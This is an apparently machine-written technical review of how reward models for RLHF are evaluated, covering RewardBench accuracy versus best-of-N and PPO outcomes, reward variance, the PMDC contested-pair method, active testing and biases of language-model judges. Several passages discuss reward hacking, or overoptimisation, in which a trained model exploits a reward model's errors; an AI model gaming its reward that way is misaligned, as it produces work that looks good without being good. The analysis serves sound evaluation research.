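Among the verifiable tests, mathematics was the best single predictor. Mathematics accuracy correlates with the ratings in the table at about 0.6, but the correlation falls close to zero without two reward models, Athene-RM-70B at the top and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B near the bottom.

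Nine reward models is a very small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measures and domains, which makes it more likely that the best one did well by luck. The best predictor came from the same site as the final votes, so it may be better at predicting what Chatbot Arena users like than at predicting quality elsewhere. Four of the paper's authors had helped build the Athene models, which came first and second, but the voting was blind, so voters could not knowingly favour them.

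### Best-of-N is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues ran a larger, two-part check on RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it rated highest, and the average test score of those answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The factuality domain predicted the test scores best. The focus and ties domains did worse, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills. The 113 reward models ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it was with nine strong ones.

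The second part used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF. RewardBench 2 identified the weak reward models, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models of about the same quality. This plateau may be partly due to Malik and colleagues reporting the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline caused by a reward model's flaws.

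Some reward models with top scores on RewardBench 2 did much worse in PPO than expected from their scores. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the language model being trained came from the Tulu line. Both lines start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. These reward models still did worse when Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model trained on very different prompts from those in the PPO run also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

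It isn't clear how far the finding about lineage extends. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best result even though it came from a different family than the Llama model. Lineage may matter less with DPO, because the language model trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't produce new answers that the reward model could misjudge.

### When accuracy would be enough

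Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse this case with normally distributed quality (variance v) and noise (variance w). If an answer scores a point above average, the part of that point that reflects real quality is, on average,

share = v / (v + w)

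The rest is luck. Accuracy depends on the same two variances. Wen and colleagues calculate the link numerically, but it also has an exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√share) / π

If a reward model's accuracy is 67%, a quarter of each apparent gain is real. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. Under these assumptions, a developer could judge a reward model by its accuracy alone, because any two reward models with the same accuracy would have the same share of real gain.

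One reward model's errors may be small and scattered, while another's are concentrated in a few kinds of answer, where a search for high scores will find them. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor predictor of when reward hacking, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls overoptimisation, will begin.

To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They let each one in turn stand in for true human preferences while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they computed the fraction of the possible improvement that the copy achieved:

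(quality after training on the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training on the true reward − starting quality)

If the language model starts at a score of 2, reaches 6 with the true reward and reaches 5 with the copy, the copy achieves 3/4 of the possible gain. The rank correlation between this fraction and accuracy on RewardBench pairs was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. So RewardBench was informative when the reward models differed a lot in quality, but not in Frick and colleagues' comparison of strong ones. Still, copies with similar accuracy often achieved quite different fractions. As best-of-N chose from more answers, quality hardly fell with one stand-in for human preferences, but with another it fell under nearly every copy.

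The choice of test pairs also mattered. Pairs of a middling answer and a poor one were the best predictors of best-of-N results, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one were the best predictors of PPO results. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimises the language model further, until most of its answers are good and the reward model has to distinguish good from very good. Ranking more than two answers per prompt helped a little, but the benefit soon shrank when the number of judgements was limited, and it was never large for PPO.

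### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can matter as much for training as the order of the scores. They study reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a particular language model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

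In an invented example, the language model responds to a prompt with a good, a fair or a poor answer, each a third of the time, and almost never with gibberish. Both reward models below score answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Answer | True quality | Score from E | Score from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

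E puts all four answers in the right order. F scores the poor answer above the fair one, so it gets one of the six pairs wrong and its accuracy is 83%. But almost all of E's scale is the gap between gibberish and the other answers.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score lies above the average. The three usual answers average 0.51 under E, so the good answer is only 0.01 above the average. Under F, they average 0.4 and the good answer is 0.6 above. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, the probability of the good answer at first grows 60 times as fast under F as under E. True quality grows only 40 times as fast, because F also pushes the language model from fair answers towards poor ones.

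In best-of-N, E is the better choice. It always picks the best candidate, however small the margin, while F picks the wrong one whenever the candidates include fair and poor answers but no good one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This probably partly explains why accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning in the experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

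Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how long training takes to raise quality by a set amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. The theorem assumes tiny training steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

The effect also appeared in real training runs. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six reward models. Five were ordinary, and the sixth was a version of ArmoRM that kept the order of the answers but squeezed their scores together. Because it kept the order, the sixth was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance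 and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model built to be slow.

High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models tested separately, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because training on an inaccurate reward model eventually leads to overoptimisation.

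Developers can partly correct for low variance. GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, divides the scores by their spread among the answers to the same prompt. This would remove most of E's disadvantage in the example, but it would also magnify any noise in scores that are so close together.

The same experiments show that accuracy can mislead when the test answers come from other language models. Razin and colleagues trained one of the five ordinary reward models only on answers from the language model they were about to train, and another only on answers from elsewhere. The first scored 66.0% on that language model's answers and 63.0% on the others, while the second scored 58.7% and 76.2%. A fixed test set of other models' answers would rank the second reward model far higher, even though it was the worse choice for training. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit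 from testing on answers by the language model in training. Their reward models differed in the share of wrong labels, which presumably hurts accuracy on all answers alike, so the choice of test answers mattered less.

### Six reward models and personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of their 2,830 response pairs contains one answer that meets a user's stated needs and one that is otherwise good but ignores them. To check the test, they used six reward models with a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger language model graded the answers against the users' needs on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a reward model, the small model scored 0.136.

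| Reward model | Accuracy on the test | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

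The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A measure that gives more weight to the top places gave 0.34 and 0.48. Two older tests of personal preferences did worse, with no rank correlation above 0.15. Ma and colleagues call their test a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer training. That is much too strong for these numbers, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

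Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, which was the least accurate but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Six cases are too few to tell whether its result is a fluke or a sign that the test misses something important.

The PPO column shows that a reward model can do well in best-of-N and still fail in training, which matters to developers who substitute best-of-N for training because it takes less compute. All six reward models improved the answers in best-of-16, but PPO with two of them made the language model worse than its starting point. Ma and colleagues had switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so flaws in the reward models could do more damage than in ordinary RLHF.

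### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Testing a change to a reward model with a full training run is expensive. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict the result from scores alone. Their method needs about 16 answers per prompt from the current language model, each scored by both the old and the new reward model. For a feature such as length, they compute the covariance between the feature and the change in score among answers to the same prompt, then average over prompts.

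For example, suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.3. Longer answers gain more, so the covariance between length and score change is positive (20), which predicts that training will make answers longer.

The calculation is similar to PMDC's. For any two answers to a prompt, the difference between their changes in score equals the new reward model's margin minus the old one's. The absolute value of that difference is PMDC's discrepancy. But PMDC searches a pool for the largest discrepancies, while Wang and colleagues keep the sign and average over ordinary answers from the language model they are about to train.

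One experiment tested the forecasts on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It used eight edited reward models, which placed more or less value on headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources, and an unedited control. Six versions of the language model were each trained with all nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs, and every forecast was fixed before the first run. Two of the eight edits made answers grow out of control, and a rule set in advance excluded them from the main analysis. For the other six, the forecasts got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where that direction was the same for all six starting models. They explained 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length.

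An alternative forecast explained only 50%. It measured how much the score drops when a program deletes a feature from an answer, much as RewardExplainer tests its proposed reasons. This forecast failed on length because a reward model that rewards headings more also gives higher scores to longer answers, which tend to contain headings, and deleting the headings doesn't measure that effect.

Predicting whether an edit makes the language model better is harder. Wang and colleagues used the average of two stronger reward models as the measure of quality, and tried to forecast the gap between the score in training and this measure. After 20 to 30 training steps, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the forecast order was nearly backwards. A short training run would have been just as misleading,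 because the observed order at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the order at step 200. When they replaced the reward model with one of three generally better ones instead of editing it, the order stayed the same. These results come from one small language model and a narrow range of reward models.

### A training run for every reward model

The main objection to downstream tests is that they are slow, expensive and noisy. Wang and colleagues estimate that one run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, and Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models to save money. With a single run per reward model, real differences are also hard to distinguish from random variation in training.

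A second problem is that the result depends on much more than the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the training algorithm, the language model's architecture, the amount of compute and other settings, and notes that nobody knows which matter most for a fair evaluation. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Wen and colleagues add that when a trained model turns out badly, the developer can't tell whether the reward model or the training process was at fault.

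The final judgement can also share the reward model's errors. If human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the resulting language model, an answer that wrongly impresses people will score well at both stages. Fixed test sets with verifiable labels reduce this risk, as does grading the trained language model on tasks with checkable answers, which Malik and colleagues did for mathematics and programming.

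Dependence on the setup is a serious flaw in a public ranking, because its readers will train different language models in different ways. It matters much less to a developer who has already chosen a language model and a training method and wants to know which reward model works best with them. The developer can first discard the weak candidates using a test that takes little compute. RewardBench 2 identified the weak candidates even for PPO. The developer then needs training runs only for the few that remain.

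## Whether picking the largest disagreements makes a fair test

Luo and colleagues present evidence that PMDC is inexpensive and gives similar results each time, which a developer needs from a test for screening reward models before a training run.

They first varied k, the number of contested pairs for every two reward models, from 2 to 100. They report that k = 5 gives nearly the same ranking as k = 100, and they count a rank correlation of 0.95 as high consistency. That threshold allows some movement, since a ranking of ten models still reaches 0.95 when four pairs of neighbours swap places.

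Luo and colleagues ran the competition five times, each time with new prompts and a newly drawn set of language models to answer them. Most reward models kept their rank or moved by one place. When they used ten randomly drawn pairs for every two reward models, instead of the pairs with the largest disagreements, the ranks varied much more between runs.

This difference is unsurprising. If two reward models choose different answers on a quarter of all response pairs, only two or three of ten random pairs can produce a win for either model, while almost every contested pair does. The random rankings were therefore based on far fewer wins.

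A stable ranking can still be wrong. The five runs changed the prompts and the language models, but all used the same six prompt sources, the same way of rescaling scores and the same selection rule. If the rescaling favours one reward model, it probably favours that model in all five runs.

### 450 judgements against 10,000

Luo and colleagues say that PMDC reduces the cost of annotation by 95.5%, because the pool has 10,000 response pairs and the oracle judges only 450 of them. (With k = 100, which their agreement rates point to, the oracle would judge 4,500 and the saving would be 55%.)

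An evaluator with a small budget would not judge all 10,000 pairs. The obvious alternative is a random sample of 450 pairs, which also saves 95.5% of the judgments. For a reward model that is right on 70% of the pool, the standard error of its measured accuracy would be about 2.2 percentage points with 450 random pairs and 0.5 with 10,000.

The random draws in the paper are a weak version of this alternative, because every two reward models were apparently compared on their own ten random response pairs. The oracle's verdict on a response pair doesn't depend on the reward models, so an evaluator can check all ten reward models against every verdict. Each of the 45 comparisons could then use 450 verdicts instead of ten. If two reward models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, about 110 of those verdicts would distinguish them, and the estimated gap between their accuracies would have a standard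 error of about 2.4 points. Luo and colleagues did not compare PMDC's ranking with one from 450 shared random verdicts, so it isn't clear that PMDC's is any more stable.

Selecting pairs by disagreement helps most when there are few reward models and they rarely differ. If two models choose different answers on only 2% of a pool of 10,000 pairs, 450 verdicts on random pairs will include about nine useful ones. An evaluator who searches the pool first will find all 200 pairs on which the models differ and can use all 450 verdicts on those.

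### What extreme pairs leave out

The ten contested pairs for two reward models are the most extreme 0.1% of the pool, so results on them do not estimate accuracy on ordinary prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the oracle on 24.9% of its contested pairs, but this doesn't mean it picks the worse answer three times out of four on ordinary prompts.

Testing on only the largest disagreements can even rank the less accurate model first. Suppose A and B choose different answers on 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs, and A is right on 1,500 of these and B on 1,000. A is then five percentage points more accurate. But A also gives extremely high scores to the rare answers that break off mid-sentence. If 20 pairs in the pool contain such an answer, the ten largest disagreements may all be among them, and B wins 10 to 0.

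Whether picking the largest disagreements is unfair depends on what the developer wants to know. In training and best-of-N sampling, one badly overrated answer can do more damage than many small errors. But scoring a good answer far too low produces just as large a discrepancy. PMDC counts both kinds of error equally, although underrating a good answer usually matters less because another good candidate can take its place.

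### Reweighting the informative cases

An evaluator can favour informative cases and still get an unbiased average. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, start from the same idea as PMDC, that some labels are more informative than others. They warn that labelling the cases on which a model is least certain will usually overestimate its error, because those cases are harder than average. To correct this, they draw cases at random with unequal probabilities, then give less weight to those that were more likely to be selected.

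For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 response pairs are highly contested. A reward model is wrong on 60 of these and on 990 of the other 9,900, so its true error rate is 10.5%. The evaluator judges 50 random pairs from each group and finds 30 errors among the contested pairs and five among the others. The raw error rate is 35%, more than three times the true one. But each judged contested pair stands for two pairs in the pool, and each of the others stands for 198. The weighted count is 30 × 2 + 5 × 198 = 1,050 errors, or 10.5%. (A real sample would come close to this figure rather than match it.)

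Kossen and colleagues use the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which does the same for cases drawn one at a time. When an evaluator labels M cases from a pool of N, the mth case gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the evaluator picked that case at that step. The estimate is the average of weight times loss, and the loss can simply be 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. If all remaining cases had the same chance, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If a case had three times that chance, its weight is about a third, as long as the budget is small compared with the pool.

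Ideally, each case's chance of selection would be proportional to its loss. In a pool of four pairs with one error, an evaluator who always picked the pair with the error would give it a weight of 1/4 and get the exact error rate, 25%, from a single label. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so active testing uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the labels. It also favors cases on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree, but disagreement only raises their chance of selection.

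Kossen and colleagues needed between a quarter and half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision when they tested image classifiers. Surrogates worked better when they made different mistakes from the tested model. On one small task, the best surrogate for a neural network was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model.

Active testing also works for language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on text classification, and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. Active testing did poorly in one setting, which they traced to many incorrect labels in the data. PMDC could have the same problem, because a search for surprising cases will also turn up the judge's mistakes.

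A poor selection rule can produce larger errors than random sampling. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on multiple-choice questions from medicine and science that had been turned into true-or-false statements. The best rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling. Selecting by the tested model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error, and a rule based on the divergence between two models' predictions made it 47 times as large. The divergence rule probably gave most questions almost no chance of selection, so the few of those that were selected had enormous weights. Mixing in a uniform distribution reduced this rule's error by more than 90%, but the error was still about four times that of random sampling.

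*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) adds predicted labels for the whole pool. Suppose a cheap judge reviews all 10,000 pairs and finds the reward model wrong on 20% of them. An expensive judge then reviews 100 random pairs and finds errors on 28%, while the cheap judge finds errors on 25% of the same 100. The sample seems to be five points harder than the pool, so the corrected estimate is 28 − 5 = 23%. The paper combines this correction with LURE's weights and derives confidence intervals for the result. It also mixes a small uniform component into the selection probabilities, so that every remaining case has some chance of being selected.

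PMDC always selects the top ten pairs and never the other 9,990, so no weighting can make the ten represent the rest. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, inverse-probability weights can recover the score on the full set if the evaluator knows the selection probabilities. They say that selected pairwise comparisons, such as those in Feng and colleagues' competition between language models, instead produce a winner or a ranking. Ling and colleagues also note that random sampling can remain competitive with more complex methods.

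### When one model's scores spread more widely

PMDC's rescaling gives every reward model the same range of scores, but a single outlier can set that range, so the typical spread may still differ between models.

A toy model, which does not come from Luo and colleagues' paper, shows what can follow. Let t be the true difference in quality between two answers, and let a and b be the errors of the two reward models. All three are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. After rescaling, B's scores spread c times as widely as A's:

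A's margin = t + a

B's margin = c(t + b)

Multiplying by c does not change B's choices, so both models are right on 75% of the pairs. A's margin minus B's is

d = (1 − c)t + a − cb

and its variance is V = (1 − c)² + 1 + c². PMDC's discrepancy D is the absolute value of d. For normal variables like these, the average of a quantity at a given d is its covariance with d, divided by V and multiplied by d. This gives:

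- true difference: d × (1 − c)/V
- A's margin: d × (2 − c)/V
- B's margin: d × c(1 − 2c)/V

If c is 1.5, V is 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5. When d is positive, A's margin averages 0.5/3.5 = 0.14 times D, B's averages −3/3.5 = −0.86 times D, and the true difference averages −0.5/3.5 = −0.14 times D. So A typically prefers the first answer, B typically prefers the second, and the second is usually better.

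If c is 3, V is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. A's margin now averages −1/14 = −0.07 times D, B's averages −15/14 = −1.07 times D, and the true difference averages −2/14 = −0.14 times D. Both models typically prefer the second answer, so the pair does not count in favor of either model.

The table shows how often each outcome occurs when D is 3.5 times the standard deviation of d, which is typical of the top ten in a pool of 10,000.

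| Spread of B's scores relative to A's | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 1.5 times | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 times | 1% | 24% | 75% |

When B's spread is 1.5 times A's, B gets 78% of the wins, although the two are equally accurate. B's margin makes up most of the discrepancy, so the search finds the pairs on which B's margin is largest, while A's margins on those pairs are ordinary. In this toy model, a preference with a larger margin is more often right.

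The direction of this effect depends on the kind of errors the models make. If B is usually accurate but occasionally far off, its largest margins may mostly be mistakes, and a wide spread would reduce its wins. The five contested pairs printed in the paper seem to fit this case better, since the reward model with the larger margin lost four of them. But Luo and colleagues picked those examples and do not report how widely each model's rescaled scores spread, so readers can't tell which models the rescaling helped.

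### Possible repairs

An evaluator could put the scores on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation instead of their range. This would make c equal to 1 in the toy model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* does this kind of rescaling with separate calibration data.

This is enough only if a one-point gap means the same thing everywhere on a model's scale. Replacing scores with ranks doesn't solve the problem, because ranks put neighbouring answers the same distance apart however much they differ in quality. When a gap's meaning varies, *Evaluator Ensembles* recommends fitting each model's scores to a common target, for example with isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. In PMDC, the target could be the oracle's verdicts on a random set of pairs. Each margin would then become a probability that the oracle prefers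 the first answer, though this would require some extra verdicts.

Even if we dropped the pairs on which both models prefer the same answer, B would still win about three quarters of the rest in the toy model with c = 1.5.

The evaluator could instead draw pairs at random from all those on which the two models prefer different answers. This needs no common scale, and it estimates the gap in accuracy. If A and B differ on 25% of the pool and A wins 60 of 100 judged pairs, the estimated gap is 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.40), or five percentage points. A random sample from the whole pool would need about 400 verdicts for the same precision. With ten reward models, however, 100 verdicts for each of the 45 comparisons would take 4,500 verdicts, while a single random sample of 400 pairs could be used for all of them.

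A few odd answers can fill the list of contested pairs even with a better scale or a filter. A diversity term like the one Feng and colleagues used would help, as would a limit of one response pair per prompt.

None of these rules reveals errors that all the reward models share, and *Evaluator Ensembles* proves that scores alone cannot reveal them. If every model gives an answer a 5, the scores are the same whether the answer deserves a 5 or a 4. To find shared errors, an evaluator needs judgments on some pairs where the models agree.

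### Test sets chosen to defeat one model

Researchers have also used models to make test sets harder, and the resulting tests were not always fair to those models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a test set. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, called the adversary, and drops the items they usually get right. Phang and colleagues filtered four language-understanding test sets with each of 18 adversaries, then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

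Filtering with stronger adversaries left items that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, partly because the filtered scores were so close together that a few items could move a model several places.

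The models used as adversaries did especially badly on their own filtered sets. Almost all of them fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Tests written by people showed a similar pattern. In two rounds of the ANLI test, people wrote items to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at about chance level on these items, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it.

PMDC avoids the most obvious form of this unfairness. It selects cases without using labels and treats both reward models in a comparison alike, so it doesn't target either model's failures. Each model also takes part in the same number of comparisons. But the choice of opponents still affects the result, because the five Skywork models may share faults that comparisons among them cannot reveal.

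Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and in a similar test, SNLI. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed about the items that survived the filter. The researchers could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. PMDC may have a similar problem if reward models differ most on pairs that also divide people, because a win on such a pair would partly reflect the judge's taste.

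## Whether an oracle can settle the contested cases

PMDC selects contested pairs without any labels, so anything its ranking shows about quality depends on the oracle's judgments. The oracle, Claude Sonnet 4, is a general language model that Anthropic released in May 2025. Two of the seven criteria in its prompt, conciseness and depth, often conflict, and the only guidance on weighing them is to find "the best balance between information content and readability". How long an answer should be therefore depends on the oracle's own preferences.

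The oracle must pick a winner every time, and it also seems to receive each pair in only one order. Luo and colleagues don't describe a second query with the answers swapped, a common precaution that would have raised the total from 450 queries to 900.

### The check on 200 contested pairs

To find out how much the choice of oracle matters, Luo and colleagues gave the same 200 contested pairs to three language-model judges. Three researchers in natural language processing also judged every pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict. The table shows how often the verdicts matched.

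| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4-Plus | Majority of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | | | 93.0% |

They conclude that PMDC's results are "largely insensitive" to the choice of oracle. But they compared only the judges' verdicts and did not publish how the reward models rank under the other two judges. The 94.5% figure is based on only 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

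The judges' errors overlap heavily. Claude differed from the researchers on 11 pairs and Gemini on 15. If these differences were unrelated, the two judges would share about one of them. But Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other on only ten pairs. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they must have differed from the researchers together on eight pairs (11 + 15 − 2 × 8 = 10). Either the judges have a taste in common that the researchers don't share, or the researchers made mistakes on those pairs. (The same arithmetic shows that the 96.0% is off by at least one pair, unless a verdict was missing.)

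### How often people agree

Agreement on ordinary response pairs is usually lower. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students compared two language models' answers to 300 prompts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people compare arguments. The last row below comes from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), in which people compared an assistant's conversations.

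| What people compared | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| PMDC's contested pairs | Not reported | 92.5% to 94.5% |
| Answers to 300 prompts | Almost 80% | About 80% to 90% |
| Dementia-care replies | Moderate (kappa 0.52) | 81.3% |
| Arguments | 56% | 72.0% |
| Conversations, without ties | Not reported | 71.9% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

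People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Where they had first called the answer only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, not far above a coin toss. On some tasks, though, people agree very closely with each other. Nine annotators rated 300 answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

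Part of PMDC's high figure may come from the majority vote. Suppose each researcher independently picks the generally preferred answer 86% of the time. Two researchers would then agree on only 76% of the pairs, but the majority of three would pick the preferred answer on 95% of them, so a judge that always picked the preferred answer would match the majority 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the researchers disagreed with one another.

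The majority vote can't explain why the judges agree so well with one another. Judges also agreed on more than 90% of pairs in *TaP*, but on only 78% in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compared models' answers for different kinds of users.

### Plain errors or shared taste

One explanation is that, in many contested pairs, one of the reward models has made an obvious error. If it gave a high score to an answer that stops partway or misses the question, almost anyone would prefer the other answer. The choice of judge would then hardly matter, which would be good for PMDC.

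*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 language-model judges, gives this explanation some support. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 94.4% of the labels in the first RewardBench, where there is a verifiable reason to prefer one answer, but only 84.3% of expert preferences between chatbot answers in MT-Bench, excluding ties. PMDC's 94.5% is much closer to the RewardBench figure.

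A large disagreement doesn't by itself make a pair easy to judge. In the toy model with equal spreads, contested pairs differ no more in quality than ordinary ones. The printed cases don't look like plain errors either. They include a pair of competent poems and a pair of answers that choose the same option for an aggressive cat.

The other explanation is that the judges and the three researchers share a preference, perhaps for thorough answers with clear headings. This would fit the printed cases in which the longer answer won. Adding judges from other companies may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that studies have found that models from different families err in the same directions.

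Each explanation could be true of some pairs. An evaluator could check by asking the human raters to mark the pairs in which one answer has an objective fault.

### What a 6% error rate does

An oracle that errs on 6% of pairs could leave the ranking unchanged or distort it, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose reward model A deserves to win 80 of 100 contested pairs against B, and the errors are random. A keeps 94% of its 80 wins, which is 75.2, and receives 6% of B's 20 wins, which is 1.2. Its observed win rate is 76.4%. In general,

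observed rate = 0.06 + 0.88 × true rate

This moves every rate towards 50%, but it doesn't change which model is ahead or break ties. If all of PMDC's errors were like this, the differences between reward models would be larger than they appear. The top model's oracle agreement rate of 91.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 97%, and the bottom model's 24.9% to about 21%.

Suppose the oracle still errs on six of the 100 pairs, but always by choosing a longer answer over a better, shorter one. In the extreme case, one reward model prefers the longer answer in every contested pair and the other prefers the shorter one.

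| Oracle's errors | A's win rate if the true rate is 80% | A's win rate if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| Random | 76.4% | 50% |
| Favour longer answers, which A prefers | 86% | 56% |
| Favour longer answers, which B prefers | 74% | 44% |

Two equally good reward models now appear to differ by 12 points, and collecting more verdicts would only make this false result look more certain. PMDC's selection could also raise the oracle's error rate. If one reward model scores long answers higher and the other scores short ones higher, their margins will tend to differ most on pairs with a large difference in length, and a length bias in the oracle affects its verdicts most on those same pairs.

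### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Order bias in the oracle mostly acts like random error. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no preference for whichever comes first. If the evaluator shuffles the answers, an oracle that favours the first one will sometimes help A and sometimes B.

The printed algorithm passes the answers to the oracle unshuffled, in the order of the language models that wrote them, so one model's answers would always come first. An order bias in the oracle would then favour that model's style and the reward models that score that style highly.

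Claude Sonnet 4 is a fairly safe choice of judge with respect to position bias. Norman and colleagues found that its rate of choosing the first answer on MT-Bench was 0.8 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Other recent tests found stronger bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test that swapped the order of the answers, judges chose the first position both times in 16.4% of comparisons of overall quality, and the second both times in 5.4%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

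A small average can hide larger effects on single pairs, because a judge may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Across 16 of the judges that Norman and colleagues audited, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about correctness, the median was 17%.

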